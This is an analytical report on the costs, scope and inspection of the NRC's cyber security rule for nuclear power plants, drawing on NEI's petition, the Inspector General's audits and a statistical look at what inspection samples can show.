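The NRC forecast the cost of the cyber security rule in its *Regulatory Analysis and Backfit Analysis*, before issuing the rule. A decade later, *Security Investments Workshop*, a presentation by NEI's senior director for security (Perkins, 2019), gave the results of an industry survey of what ten plants spent. *Fuel Cycle Facility Cyber Security Implementation Costs* (Ashkeboussi, 2016) gave NEI's estimate of inspection fees under a cyber rule the NRC was then drafting for facilities that process nuclear fuel, not for power plants.

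| Cost at one site | Estimate | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the cyber security programme | $1.19 million, once | NRC forecast, in 2008 dollars |
| Running the programme | $275,000 a year | NRC forecast, in 2008 dollars |
| Labour and support for the programme | $0.65 million to $2.5 million, average $1.33 million | Industry survey presented by Perkins, in 2018 dollars |
| Preparing for and hosting an inspection | No separate figure | Neither the NRC nor NEI split it out |
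| NRC fees for one inspection | About $85,000 | Ashkeboussi, 2016, for a fuel facility |

Perkins did not say whether the survey figures were yearly, but they probably were. The same presentation gave an average operating budget of about $14 million per plant for guards, training and drills, which is close to the industry's yearly total divided by the number of plants. If the survey figures were also yearly, a cyber programme cost about four times as much to run as the NRC had forecast, after adjusting for inflation. Ten plants are a small sample, and NEI had an interest in showing a high figure. Even so, $1.33 million was less than the cost of four guard posts, which Perkins put at $356,000 each on average.

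The NRC's arithmetic helps to explain the gap. An appendix, *Incremental Licensee Activities and Cost Equations*, allows 172 hours for writing the cyber security plan and 5,000 hours for assessing the plant's systems and setting up the programme. It adds $375,000 for equipment and an hour's training for each of 2,000 people. A plant with 1,000 critical digital assets had to make 147,000 decisions about security controls, so 5,000 hours would have left about two minutes for each. Plants could save time by assessing identical devices together, but two minutes is still very little time to work out how someone might attack a device such as a pump controller.

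The yearly $275,000 covered only a repeat of the training and $75,000 for maintaining equipment. It included no staff time for rechecking controls, assessing newly discovered software flaws or answering inspectors' questions.

In its 2021 reply to an NEI petition, the NRC acknowledged that it had underestimated the cost of carrying out the rule, and said plants had identified far more critical digital assets than it expected. The number of assets cannot fully explain the underestimate, because the yearly forecast left out most of the continuing work regardless of how many devices a plant had.

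The NRC and NEI disagreed in much the same way about fuel facilities, where the agency's draft put the cost of the new rule at $273,000 per facility and Ashkeboussi put it at about $1.8 million. The draft assumed that creating a cyber security team would cost nothing. Ashkeboussi added the cost of recruitment, $300,000 for software and $100,000 for testing, and raised the hardware estimate from $120,000 to $600,000. NEI was contesting parts of the rule, so its numbers may be high, but the NRC was plainly wrong to leave out the cost of a new team of specialists.

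Inspection fees look small compared with what plants spend on cyber security. Ashkeboussi assumed that four inspectors would each spend 80 hours on preparation, inspection and paperwork, at $263 an hour. Teams at power plants also had four members until 2026. If their inspections cost the same, a visit every two years came to about $42,000 a year, or 3 percent of the average programme cost in Perkins's survey. A team of three visiting every three years would cost about half as much, or $21,000 a year, at the same rate. The hourly rate has probably risen since 2016, but even twice that saving would be a small part of a plant's cyber security spending.

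The NRC Office of the Inspector General also checked whether the agency had billed plants correctly for these inspections. It found that one inspector had recorded 29 hours under the wrong billing code, but found no plant that had paid too much or too little.

Preparation may well cost more than the fees, because staff have to find documents, explain them and accompany inspectors around the site. At the $100 an hour the NRC's forecast used for ordinary staff, 1,000 hours of this work would cost $100,000. Nobody has published the actual hours, which would be more useful for judging the inspections than another estimate of the whole programme's cost. Most of the 2018 inspections overran the NRC's estimate, so they presumably took more staff time than plants had planned.

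### NEI's petition to narrow the rule

In 2014, NEI mainly objected to the number of devices plants had to protect. In *Petition to Amend 10 CFR 73.54*, Pietrangelo (2014), NEI's chief nuclear officer, asked the NRC on NEI's behalf to rewrite the part of the rule that defines which systems plants must protect. Pietrangelo called this the most important near-term improvement the NRC could make to its cyber regulation.

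NEI wanted the rule to cover only systems associated with equipment needed to prevent significant damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel, or with equipment whose failure would cause a scram, the rapid shutdown of a reactor. The rule would probably still have covered the pump controller from earlier sections, because the pump helps keep the core cool, but it would no longer have covered the telephones for alerting local officials to an accident.

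Pietrangelo argued that the rule was meant to prevent radiological sabotage. He said plants already knew which equipment they had to defend against armed attackers and truck bombs, and should defend the same equipment against hackers. Instead, plants had identified hundreds or thousands of digital devices, including fax machines, pagers and the calculators that emergency staff used. In an industry comparison, fewer than 10 percent of the devices had safety-related functions and fewer than 1 percent were related to radiological sabotage.

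A long list of devices also raised the cost of screening, because more people had to be checked. A related regulation required plants to recheck the criminal and credit histories of people with extensive access to the covered systems at least every three years, and to reassess them psychologically every five. Two licensees told the commissioners at a closed briefing in February 2014 that their costs were substantially above the NRC's forecast, but the petition did not give their figures.

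NEI did not apply its own principle strictly. Equipment that can cause a scram may have no direct connection to a radiation release. Pietrangelo kept such equipment in the proposed rule because it would otherwise have fallen under the electricity grid's cyber standards, and the industry preferred to deal with a single regulator.

The petition also cited the early inspection results as evidence. By March 2014 the NRC had carried out 24 inspections and found 20 violations of Milestone 2, the requirement to identify critical systems and devices, at 17 sites. Thirteen more violations, under Milestone 6, also concerned identifying devices. Pietrangelo said the 33 violations had little or no safety significance and showed how confusing the rule was. The petition asked the NRC to keep using enforcement discretion until it changed the rule's wording.

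The number of plants that made the same kind of mistake suggests that the requirement was unclear, but it does not show that the missing devices were unimportant. Some plants may have misread the rule, while others may have searched carelessly. The petition did not describe the devices, so outsiders cannot tell how often each happened.

### Why the NRC refused

The NRC took seven years to decide on NEI's petition. In *Status Update*, an email from the agency to NEI, Lopez (2020) explained that the staff had waited so that they could first inspect some completed programmes and then review the rule. The petition was on the agenda when the NRC met NEI and four power companies to plan that review (NRC, *Public Meeting Schedule*, 2019). By the time the NRC denied the petition in August 2021, plants had already built the programmes that NEI had wanted to shrink.

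The NRC's main reason was that a device can contribute to radiological sabotage indirectly. A maintenance laptop cannot damage a reactor core, but an attacker could use it to reach a controller that can. In its denial, the NRC said it had deliberately included such devices to close off routes of attack. It had included emergency systems because they limit the harm if sabotage succeeds. It also rejected NEI's complaint that the public had no chance to comment on the wording, since the 2006 proposal had covered safety, security and emergency preparedness.

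This is a good answer to NEI's 1 percent figure. Armed attackers have to reach the equipment they want to destroy, so guards can concentrate on it, but a hacker can start with an unimportant device and move from there to others. Counting only the devices that could directly cause a release leaves out most of the devices a hacker could go through to reach them.

In a harder case from the public comments, one commenter complained that inspectors treated backup valve-position indicators as critical, which added hundreds of components to the list. The commenter argued that tampering with them might delay the operators' response but would not affect safety. A delay of a few minutes may not matter in an accident where operators have half an hour to act, but it could if they need to act at once. The NRC replied that each plant had to analyse its own devices, and gave the same answer about the fax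 machines.

The NRC received 19 submissions; 15 supported the petition and two opposed it. The opponents warned that an attack on unprotected communications could stop a plant from notifying emergency responders. The NRC agreed that NEI's change would probably make this more likely. NEI had offered only "prudent business practices" to protect the devices it wanted to remove from the rule, and the NRC could not have inspected those practices under the rule.

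The NRC accepted that plants were protecting some devices unnecessarily. It blamed licensees for taking a "conservative approach" to deciding what was critical, and proposed better guidance instead of a new rule. But the NRC's inspections had given plants a reason to be cautious, because leaving a device off the list risked a violation, while listing one unnecessarily only added work. The law firm Morgan Lewis reported that participants in the NRC's 2019 review named past inspections and broad definitions as causes of the problem.

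While the petition was pending, Senator Ed Markey made the opposite case. E&E News reported that in his 2017 letter to the NRC, he cited "phishing" and "watering hole" intrusions into nuclear companies' networks. Phishing uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving an attacker access, and a watering-hole attack plants malware on a website the targets are likely to visit. Markey suggested that the NRC widen the rule and asked whether it should update its guidance to reflect more severe attacks.

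The NRC said the threat did not involve the digital assets it regulated, so the intrusions do not show that the existing rule had failed or that it covered too little. The intrusions do support keeping intermediate devices under the rule, because someone who breaks into an office network may look for a way to reach the plant's own equipment. But Markey's letter does not address the complaint about fax machines, and staff who have to document harmless devices have less time to protect the ones an attacker could use.

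The evidence therefore supports NEI's complaint that plants were spending effort on the wrong devices, but not its proposed remedy. Removing emergency communications and indirect routes of attack from the rule would have shortened the list of covered devices, but with a large loss of protection.

### Less work for each device

When NEI filed its petition, plants could already reduce the work by using the industry guide NEI 13-10 to apply fewer controls to less important devices. If 900 of a plant's 1,000 devices were "indirect" and each needed about a tenth of the usual controls, the number of decisions would fall by roughly four fifths, from 147,000 to about 28,000, without removing any devices from the list.

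Pietrangelo acknowledged the guide but argued that it could not solve the underlying problem, because plants still had to identify and assess devices that did not matter. His argument was fair, but the petition's figures reflected the burden less accurately once plants no longer had to treat minor devices the same way as a reactor's safety controls.

In 2017 the NRC refused NEI's February request to endorse the fifth version of the guide, which would have changed how plants sorted their devices. That version replaced "safety" with "safety-related" in the test for direct devices. "Safety-related" is a formal classification that excludes some equipment plants rely on during emergencies.

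The NRC explained its objection in a letter that July, *Nuclear Energy Institute 13-10, "Cyber Security Control Assessments," Revision 5* (2017). One chapter of each plant's safety analysis report examines a set of possible accidents. Under NEI's wording, a device could have lost its "direct" status if it was not formally safety-related and was needed only in an accident outside that chapter. It would then have needed far fewer controls, even though compromising it could seriously affect safety.

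The NRC sent back a marked-up version. It wanted the test to include any equipment, whatever its formal classification, that a plant relied on to keep the reactor's cooling system intact, shut the reactor down safely or prevent a serious release. This was sensible, because an attacker would have no reason to choose targets by the plant's classification. NEI produced a sixth version, which the NRC later cited in denying the petition as a way for plants to concentrate on the devices with the greatest consequences.

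Plants may soon also be able to shorten their lists of critical digital assets. InfraShield (2026), a company that sells cyber security services to nuclear plants, reported that the NRC had accepted a seventh revision of NEI 08-09, the template for nearly every plant's cyber security plan. At an NEI workshop, speakers from the owners of Salem, Hope Creek and Prairie Island said they expected savings from adopting it early, partly from "aggressively trimming" their lists. InfraShield gave no figures for the savings and noted that the change could cost millions of dollars. Inspectors will need to check which assets plants remove.

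### Late and repetitive requests

The best evidence that the inspections themselves were a burden comes from a 2026 audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, which examined 109 first requests for information from the routine inspections that began in 2022. Inspectors sent 64 percent of the requests less than the standard 120 days before the visit. In 46 percent, they gave the plant less than the full 36 days to answer. In thirteen, they gave it 20 days or fewer, and in some of those as few as eight.

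The third request often arrived on the Friday before the inspection, and the staff who had to answer it by Monday typically had that Friday off. At Beaver Valley in 2025, the inspectors sent it on Wednesday instead. Plant staff said they felt better prepared, and inspectors identified possible problems early. One inspection is weak evidence that the earlier request helps, but sending it earlier cost nothing.

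Inspectors told the auditors that plants consistently met the deadlines, so the late requests probably did not deprive inspectors of much information. But plants had to gather it in a hurry. Late requests could also leave the NRC's own contractors short of time, since they sometimes had to read one plant's answers while inspecting another. The auditors found that inspectors often treated the target dates as flexible, and that some adapted an old request without consulting the current guidance.

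Licensees also complained about the information the NRC requested. In the Inspector General's survey of licensees, 9 of 11 respondents said the first request included unnecessary or redundant information. The survey was small and voluntary, and licensees with a grievance were probably more likely to reply, so the result may not represent the industry. But inspectors confirmed part of the complaint, telling the auditors that the NRC already had some of the documents it requested, such as the cyber security plans.

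Much of the remaining repetition occurs because the NRC disposes of a plant's other documents after each inspection. A plant could reduce the work by keeping its previous answer and sending it again with the changes marked, and the NRC would not have to store anything sensitive.

The NRC trained its inspectors on a new request on February 19, 2026, and finalized it five days later. The NRC moved the detailed questions to the second request and set clear target dates for sending each request and receiving the answer. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reviewed the new guidance and closed its recommendation.

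Closing the recommendation shows that the guidance has improved, but it doesn't show that requests now go out on time. The NRC already had a 120-day standard and missed it almost two-thirds of the time. The Inspector General could check this by repeating its count after the first year or two of inspections under the new guidance. Sending requests on time would make inspections easier for plants without reducing what inspectors examine. The longer interval between visits, by contrast, saves plants money by reducing the number of inspections, which gives inspectors fewer chances to find problems.

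## What the Inspector General and the NRC's own review concluded

The count of late requests comes from the Inspector General's third audit of the cyber inspections. The first two audits came out in 2014 and 2019, and the NRC also assessed its own cyber security programme in 2019. The reviews reached mostly favourable conclusions, but they addressed different questions.

### The 2014 audit

In October 2013, when inspectors were still checking plants against Milestones 1–7, Dingbaum's team began examining whether the inspection programme was adequate. Over about six months, the auditors interviewed managers and inspectors from headquarters and all four regions, as well as people from the industry. They observed inspections at Quad Cities in Illinois and Vogtle in Georgia. They had already observed two others and attended the inspectors' training at Idaho National Laboratory.

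The Inspector General and the NRC's own review concluded that the NRC had "adequate management controls", meaning its organisation, staffing, monitoring and communication. Dingbaum's report cites Stuxnet, malware built to attack industrial control systems, and notes that potential attackers range from individuals to nation states. Even a well-organised agency can send inspectors who would miss a weakness that such attackers could exploit.

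Dingbaum's report made no recommendations, but it described difficulties with training and staffing. Funding problems had helped to delay a formal training programme, and several inspectors had retired or become eligible to retire in 2013. The NRC had a training and qualification programme by August 2015, about when Dingbaum expected one, but the staffing problem lasted longer.

### The 2019 audit

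The second audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General examined whether the inspections provided reasonable assurance that plants adequately protected their digital systems. Auditors observed inspections in October and November 2018 at Browns Ferry in Alabama, Susquehanna in Pennsylvania and Waterford 3 in Louisiana. They also sat in on the forums where NRC staff discuss findings, and interviewed licensees and NEI. They concluded that the inspections "generally" provided that assurance.

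Watching inspectors can show an auditor whether they are competent and follow their procedure, but not how many weaknesses they miss. One way to estimate that number is to send a second team to the same plant, which none of the three audits did. Suppose the first team found four weaknesses and the second independently found six, including two that the first team had found. The first team would have caught a third of the second team's findings. If it caught the same share of all the weaknesses, there would be about 12, and it would have missed eight. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to find the easy ones.

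The auditors identified a limit of the inspections, which they described as "largely programmatic and compliance based". For the pump controller, inspectors could confirm that the plant had assessed the device and applied the promised controls, but they had no agreed measure of how well those controls worked, such as how soon staff would notice an altered setting.

To the auditors, a fully performance-based inspection would concentrate on measurable results. They drew on guidance for industrial control systems from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recommends testing a copy of the system or passively monitoring the real one, because ordinary security tools can disrupt equipment that runs a physical process. The auditors found that licensees already did some of this, testing manufacturers' software updates in laboratories and using tools to monitor logs and boundary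 devices in real time. Much of the evidence for such an inspection therefore already existed, and the NRC needed a consistent way to use it.

The NRC had some excuse for not having done so, since it could not change the programme until it had checked every plant against the full rule. The Inspector General's motive was also partly to save effort, as the auditors thought the broad inspections were effective but took too much work to continue. They expected performance measures to make inspections more efficient without reducing assurance, and recommended that the NRC "develop and implement" suitable ones, such as testing or log analysis, that licensees could use to show that their programmes kept working.

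The Inspector General's other recommendation was that the NRC identify gaps in skills and plan how to close them. The NRC had no full-time staff with technical knowledge comparable to the contractors', and its staff did not know how much the agency would keep using contractors. Of the 224 people in the regional divisions that supplied the inspectors, 59 could already retire, and another 12 would be able to by the end of September 2020. Those figures include people who did not inspect cyber security, so they are only a rough guide to how many cyber inspectors might leave.

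The staff considered that work complete on June 28, 2019, 24 days after the audit came out. They relied mainly on an agency-wide workforce planning programme that had started before the audit (Baker, 2019, *Status of Recommendations*). The Inspector General asked for more information, met the staff in July and closed the recommendation in August. The recommendation was closed quickly, but it had asked for strategies, not a certain number of expert inspectors.

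### The NRC's own assessment

The NRC's Cyber Security Branch began its assessment in January 2019 to gather views on the rule, the guidance, the plants' programmes and the inspections. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Completes Power Reactor Cyber Security Program Assessment* (2019), these views came from licensees, NEI, staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and the NRC's own headquarters staff and inspectors. The NRC also held two public meetings and a closed one.

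In *NRC Power Reactor Cyber Security Today and Tomorrow*, Beardsley (2021) called the assessment team independent. That seems generous, because the team's leader worked in the Cyber Security Branch, which Beardsley headed. The method was good for learning what frustrated the people who worked under the programme, but it could not establish how well the plants would withstand an attack.

The main criticism was that plants were protecting many devices that might pose no risk to the public. Participants also wanted clearer rules for devices left off the critical list, a different kind of inspection in future, and controls designed for industrial equipment. The last request has a good practical basis, because locking out a user after several wrong passwords makes sense on an office computer but could keep an operator from controlling a pump during an emergency.

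Some participants suggested aligning the NRC's policy with the electricity grid's cyber standards. This is reasonable for equipment that connects a plant to the grid, where a nuclear plant resembles any other power station, but it is a poor fit for the backup pump, because the grid standards are meant to keep electricity flowing, not to keep a reactor cool. The NRC released an executive summary of the assessment (Morgan Lewis, 2019), so outsiders can see an outline of the criticisms but not the detailed feedback behind them.

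At a public meeting in June 2019, someone asked whether the NRC would object to changing plants' commitments through guidance while leaving their approved plans untouched. The staff replied that they did not intend to modify commitments at that time and would use the proper process if they later needed to (Bergemann, 2019, *Meeting Summary of the Category 2 Public Meeting on June 17, 2019*). The question was a good one because a plan can keep the same wording while new guidance changes which devices it covers.

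The director responsible, Shana Helton, ordered an action plan in August. Helton (2019), in *Nuclear Power Reactor Cyber Security Program Assessment Next Steps and Action Plan*, told staff to start immediately on narrowing the list of emergency preparedness devices, and to explore performance indicators in the longer term. The memo also gave four cautions about any change:

- It must not harm other parts of the programme.
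- Staff must carry it through consistently in all the guidance.
- Staff must do a backfit analysis if one is necessary. This is the NRC's formal assessment of new requirements for plants it has already licensed.
- It must not create an unreasonable risk to public health and safety.

The last caution is the hardest to apply, because to tell whether a shorter list of devices had made plants less secure, the NRC would need to measure their security before and after the change.

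The NRC finished the action plan in October 2019. Most of the target dates below come from *2019 Cyber Security Assessment Action Plan* (Beardsley, 2019). The later papers come from the references in the NRC's current inspection procedure.

| Task | Target | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which emergency preparedness devices are critical | February 2020 | NEI paper dated March 2020, and an NRC response |
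| The same for equipment connecting the plant to the grid | May 2020 | NEI paper dated July 2020, and an NRC response in August |
| The same for safety equipment | May 2020 | NEI paper dated July 2020, and an NRC response |
| The same for security equipment | June 2020 | NEI paper dated June 2021, and an NRC response |
| Make definitions consistent | With the next guidance updates | The NRC updated Regulatory Guide 5.71 in 2023 |
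| Write a new inspection procedure | December 2020 | Issued September 2021, used from January 2022 |

The plan also included a long-term review of the security controls. In November 2019 the review had no leader or date, and Beardsley's slide marked it as a low priority for the industry. The NRC did not propose cutting the controls in its guide until 2026.

The NRC also cited the assessment when it denied NEI's petition. NEI did not get the rule changed, but it drafted the papers on how to decide which devices the rule covers.

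### What became of the performance measures

The industry had itself proposed performance indicators at a closed meeting on May 29, 2019, days before the Inspector General published the second audit. In July, the NRC staff accepted the Inspector General's recommendation for performance measures. Baker wrote in August that the Inspector General would close the recommendation after verifying that the NRC had "developed and implemented" the measures.

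That October the staff promised a new inspection procedure by November 2020 and said some licensees were working on proposals for performance tests. In a second *Status of Recommendations*, dated December, Baker (2019) kept the recommendation open and repeated the condition for closing it.

The NRC issued the procedure on September 3, 2021. It let plants volunteer performance figures, or have inspectors watch a simulated attack in return for a shorter inspection. A week later Gavrilas (2021), in *Staff Response Update to the Office of the Inspector General's Audit*, asked to close the recommendation because the procedure "enables" licensees to use measures and tests. The Inspector General agreed on September 15. Rivera (2021), in *Status of Recommendations*, reasoned that the NRC had met the intent of the recommendation by developing measures "for implementation" through the procedure. Inspectors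 would not use the procedure until January 2022, so no plant had yet supplied a figure or run a test under it.

Permitting a test arguably satisfied the recommendation. It asked for measures by which licensees "can demonstrate" that their programmes work, and the procedure gave them a way to do so. A compulsory test might also have counted as a new requirement and needed the backfit analysis that Helton mentioned.

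The case against is stronger, because Baker's condition was that the NRC implement the measures, and nobody has taken up the option, so it has produced no measurements. The 2019 auditors had also explained that licensees report the NRC's ordinary performance indicators and that each indicator has a threshold based on risk. Reporting the cyber figures is voluntary, and the current procedure sets no such thresholds for them. A plant with 30 unfixed software flaws doesn't have to report that number, and if it does, inspectors have no set level at which to call it a problem.

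Several of the figures also measure compliance more than resistance to attack. Plants can report how many scans they missed or how many configuration changes they failed to document, but none of the figures measures how quickly staff notice an intrusion. The NRC could have asked every plant for a figure close to that without staging an attack. For example, licensees could use their existing logs to report how long staff usually take to review a suspicious event at a boundary device.

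In 2026 the Inspector General's auditors called the inspections "performance-based" without returning to the question, though the 2019 auditors had thought that description only partly true. NRC staff use the same phrase for a rule that sets a result and lets each plant choose how to achieve it. But by the 2019 definition inspectors would need measured results, and the 2026 audit includes no test results or voluntary figures from any plant.

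### What "robust and adaptive" meant in 2026

In the third audit, which ran from May 2025 to February 2026, the NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the inspection programme was robust and adapted to changing cyber threats. The auditors defined both terms by reference to the NRC, which makes the conclusion less reassuring than it sounds.

They defined a *robust* programme as one with a sound foundation of qualified inspectors, efficient and effective processes, and enough resources. An *adaptive* programme changes as its environment does. As evidence that the NRC adapts, they cited its use of lessons from past inspections, its expert staff and contractors, its regular contact with the industry, and its updates to advanced training. They gave no example of a change that inspectors had made in response to a new method of attack.

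All three audits examined how the NRC inspects, but none tested whether a plant could resist an attack. A programme could therefore meet the definition of "robust" even if the plants it covers were easy to break into.

Even as a description of the agency, "robust" doesn't quite fit the auditors' findings of unclear guidance, poorly defined training requirements, redundant tasks and inaccurate time records. The auditors called the programme "fundamentally" robust and treated these problems as inefficiencies. That is fair for the late requests, since plants still met the deadlines. Unclear guidance is more serious because it affects whether inspectors recognise a failure.

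The auditors interviewed inspectors and contractors, surveyed licensees, analysed inspection records and observed one inspection, at Beaver Valley in August 2025. That inspection took place a month after inspectors had begun working to the minimum requirements and before the NRC issued the 2026 procedure. The auditors therefore did not see the kind of inspection that had produced most of the findings since 2022, or the kind that plants receive now.

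Four of the nine recommendations concerned the codes that staff use to record their time. Eight inspectors in three regions had recorded cyber-related work, such as attending the forum as observers or training for the qualification, under a code for safety oversight. The NRC uses these records to plan its budget, so such bookkeeping errors may lead it to underestimate how many people it needs to inspect security.

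### The inspectors

At the time of the 2026 audit, the NRC's 24 qualified cyber inspectors had about three years' experience on average. Some had more than six years, and eight had less than one. If the NRC chose two of the 24 at random for each team, 57 percent of teams would include at least one inspector with less than a year's experience, and on 10 percent of teams both inspectors would have less than a year. Managers can avoid the least experienced pairings, but inspectors' regional assignments and other inspections limit the choice.

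Inspectors will also get less practice. With two inspectors on each inspection, 24 people would average 2.3 inspections a year if there were 27 inspections, but only 1.6 if there were 19. To stay qualified, an inspector needs to attend an annual meeting and complete only one cyber inspection every three years. That could mean a single week on site in three years, while methods of attack change much faster.

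The auditors found that inspectors received little training to fill the gap. Inspectors did not have to retake the advanced course when the NRC updated it, and some said the qualification programme did not describe how inspections now work. The NRC's contract with its outside specialists provided for quarterly training sessions on subjects including inspection techniques and digital forensics, but the agency had not asked for them, because of difficulties with the contractors' schedules.

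### The staff's replies

NRC staff responded to the recommendations in July 2026. The table covers the five recommendations about inspections and training, using the replies and decisions published by the NRC Office of the Inspector General. The office classed the four open recommendations as "resolved", meaning it had accepted the staff's plan but was still waiting for them to carry it out.

| Recommendation | What the staff proposed | Status and target date |
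|---|---|---|
| Clarify how to apply and judge controls | Study how consistent the first 18 months of inspections are | Open; September 2027 |
| Explain the Cyber Security Issues Forum in the inspection procedure | Update the forum's charter instead | Open; September 2026 |
| Require periodic refresher training | Record the annual meeting and let inspectors watch selected sessions | Open; December 2026 |
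| Set a schedule for training by contractors | Add recorded sessions to the NRC's training system | Open; September 2026 |
| Improve the requests for information | Revised guidance, finished in February | Closed |

The NRC's reply on refresher training changes little. Inspectors already had to attend the annual meeting, which the NRC cancelled in 2025 because of its furlough. The Inspector General will close the recommendation once the manual says clearly that inspectors must either attend the meeting or watch the recording. Recording it will help those who are away on other inspections, but it does not require anyone to retake the advanced course.

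The contractors are unlikely to provide much more training. The auditors had expected the three-year inspection cycle to give the contractors more time to teach, but the staff replied that coming cuts to the contractors' budget would restrict new training. The Inspector General accepted this and will close the recommendation when the recordings are in the training system, although it had also asked for a schedule of sessions. It also accepted less than it first requested with the performance measures in 2021.

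## What documents, interviews and walkdowns can verify

NRC inspectors, like the Inspector General's auditors, normally do not test a plant's defences themselves. How much they can establish from documents, interviews, walkdowns and settings depends on the claim they are checking.

Suppose the pump controller from earlier sections sits on a network that sends readings to the plant's offices through a one-way data diode. The plant could make five claims about this protection, each generally harder to verify than the one before:

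| Claim | Documents | Interviews | Walkdown | Settings and logs | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan requires a diode here | Settle it | Show whether staff know the rule | Adds nothing | Add nothing | Adds nothing |
| The diode is there and faces the right way | Show that the plant bought and fitted one | Weak evidence | Strong evidence | Confirm the set-up | Confirms that nothing flows back |
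| Every route to the controller's network has one | Show the routes the plant knows about | May reveal informal workarounds | May reveal an extra cable | May reveal unlisted equipment | May find a missed route |
| The diode and its alarms keep working | Show the plant's own test results | Show who responds to an alarm | Shows one day | Best evidence over time | Shows one day |
| A capable attacker could not reach the controller | Give the plant's reasoning | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Show past attempts, if the plant recorded them | Best evidence, but only for the attacks tried |

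### From the plan to the attacker

A walkdown is good evidence that a data diode is in place, because the protection is physical. An inspector can follow the cables and see which side connects to the office network. But a firewall relies on rules stored in software, so two identical boxes in the same rack may block very different traffic. The inspector has to read the rules and confirm that they came from the installed firewall, not from an old file.

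E&E News reported that data diodes, "when properly configured", effectively guarantee that outside hackers can't break into the networks behind them. But even a perfect diode can't stop traffic on an ordinary cable that bypasses it, so someone has to look for other routes into the network. The plant's network diagram shows only the routes its staff know about.

*Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a paper for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, lists several ways to look for connected equipment without disturbing it. A tester can read the tables in which network switches record what is attached to them, examine the settings of routers, trace the wires, or listen to the traffic already on the network. Any of these methods could find a device missing from the diagram, but they could also miss one, such as a modem that is unplugged that week or a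 device that sends nothing while the tester listens.

Logs are the main evidence that a diode has kept working. If a plant has a monitor beside the diode, an inspector could read months of the monitor's records. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General found in 2019 that inspectors did not routinely do this for every boundary device. For the devices they skipped, they could know how the plant had set up the boundary but not how it had worked in practice.

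A log with no alarms can mean either that nothing crossed the boundary the wrong way or that the monitor had stopped working. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) advises organisations to consider what happens when a network sensor fails. The plant can find out which is true by sending a harmless signal that should set off the alarm. According to the NRC, licensees already have to test their intrusion monitoring tools at random and carry out periodic functional tests. An inspector can learn much more from the results of those tests than from the monitor's purchase order.

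Interviews help most when inspectors can check the answers. Inspectors might ask who receives the monitor's alarm at three in the morning and what that person does next, then look up how staff handled the last real alarm. If the answer differs from the record, the inspectors have probably learned something they could not have learned from the procedure or the equipment.

None of this shows that a capable attacker would fail. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) describes an indictment alleging that Russian intelligence officers broke into the networks of companies that make control systems and hid malware in their legitimate software updates. A technician who loaded such an update from a USB drive would carry the malware past the diode and let the attacker in, even if the diode was in the plan, correctly fitted,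 on every network route and in perfect working order.

The NRC does not instruct its inspectors to verify this last claim. Stouffer and colleagues say an assessment establishes that controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce "the desired outcome" for the system's security. The NRC procedure uses nearly the same words for the first two parts, but for the third it instructs inspectors to ensure that the licensee is verifying that its controls are "consistent with the cybersecurity controls credited" in its plan. An inspector can therefore complete this check without deciding whether those controls would stop an attacker.

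The licensee's periodic analysis must address whether the controls protect against the design basis threat. But the inspector's task is to verify that the licensee carried out an appropriate analysis, not to repeat it.

### What a sample can show

Inspectors can check only a small part of a plant, and simple arithmetic shows how much they might miss. Suppose a plant has 1,000 critical digital assets, 10 of which have a serious flaw, and inspectors choose 30 at random. The chance that the first device is sound is 990 in 1,000. If it is, the chance that the second is also sound is 989 in 999, and so on for 30 devices:

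**Chance of finding at least one flawed device = 1 − (990/1,000 × 989/999 × … × 961/971) ≈ 26 percent**

So the inspectors would come away with a clean result almost three times out of four. They do much better if the problem is common:

| Flawed devices out of 1,000 | Chance that a random 30 include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 50 | 79 percent |
| 100 | 96 percent |

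Inspectors would have to check 258 devices, more than a quarter of the plant's total, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10 flawed ones.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean sample can show. If 93 of the 1,000 devices were flawed, a random sample of 30 would miss them all about one time in 20. So by the usual 95 percent standard, a clean sample of 30 cannot rule out a flaw rate of just over 9 percent. That rate may be acceptable for an office's desktop computers, but it may be too high where one flawed device could be enough for an attacker.

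These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a flawed device when they examine one. If they do so only half the time, their chance of catching at least one of the 10 falls from 26 percent to about 14 percent, and a clean sample is compatible with a flaw rate of up to about 19 percent. The assumption matters because many inspectors are fairly new to the work, and inspectors and licensees often disagree about what counts as adequate.

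NRC inspectors choose three critical systems. These may contain 30 devices in total, but the devices in each system probably share a manufacturer, a maintenance team and a set of procedures, so they tend to be sound or flawed together. Inspecting them therefore reveals less about the plant than inspecting 30 devices chosen separately. If a plant had 50 critical systems and five were badly maintained, a random choice of three would include at least one of the five only 28 percent of the time.

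Checking a small sample of systems is much better for finding bad practice across a whole plant than for finding the one device that somebody forgot. If nobody at the plant scans USB drives, for example, inspectors will see this in almost any system they check.

The NRC has good reason not to choose its systems at random. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 devices could directly affect reactor safety and five of those 100 are flawed. A random sample of 30 devices from the whole plant would include at least one of the five about 14 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a random sample of 30 from the 100 safety-related devices. Stouffer and colleagues also warn that a sampling method should not inadvertently leave out higher-risk devices such as firewalls.

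However, the second sample gives no estimate for the other 900 devices. It may also make the plant look more secure than it is, because staff probably take most care of the equipment they know is important. This matters because attackers can start with a neglected laptop instead of going directly for important equipment.

Inspectors could keep most of the benefit by choosing, for example, 20 devices by risk and 10 at random. Ten random devices would show little about one plant, since a clean result would be compatible with a flaw rate as high as 26 percent. But the NRC expects to inspect 19 plants a year. If it pooled the results and all 190 random devices were sound, it could be 95 percent confident that the average flaw rate at those plants was below about 1.6 percent. It could also track the rate from year to year. It can't do this with the present totals because inspectors choose each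 sample by judgement.

### Devices that are not on the list

All these calculations assume that the inventory is complete. Inspectors would miss an unlisted device even if they checked all 1,000 on the list. Choosing devices by risk does not directly help, because nobody has assessed the risk of a device they do not know about.

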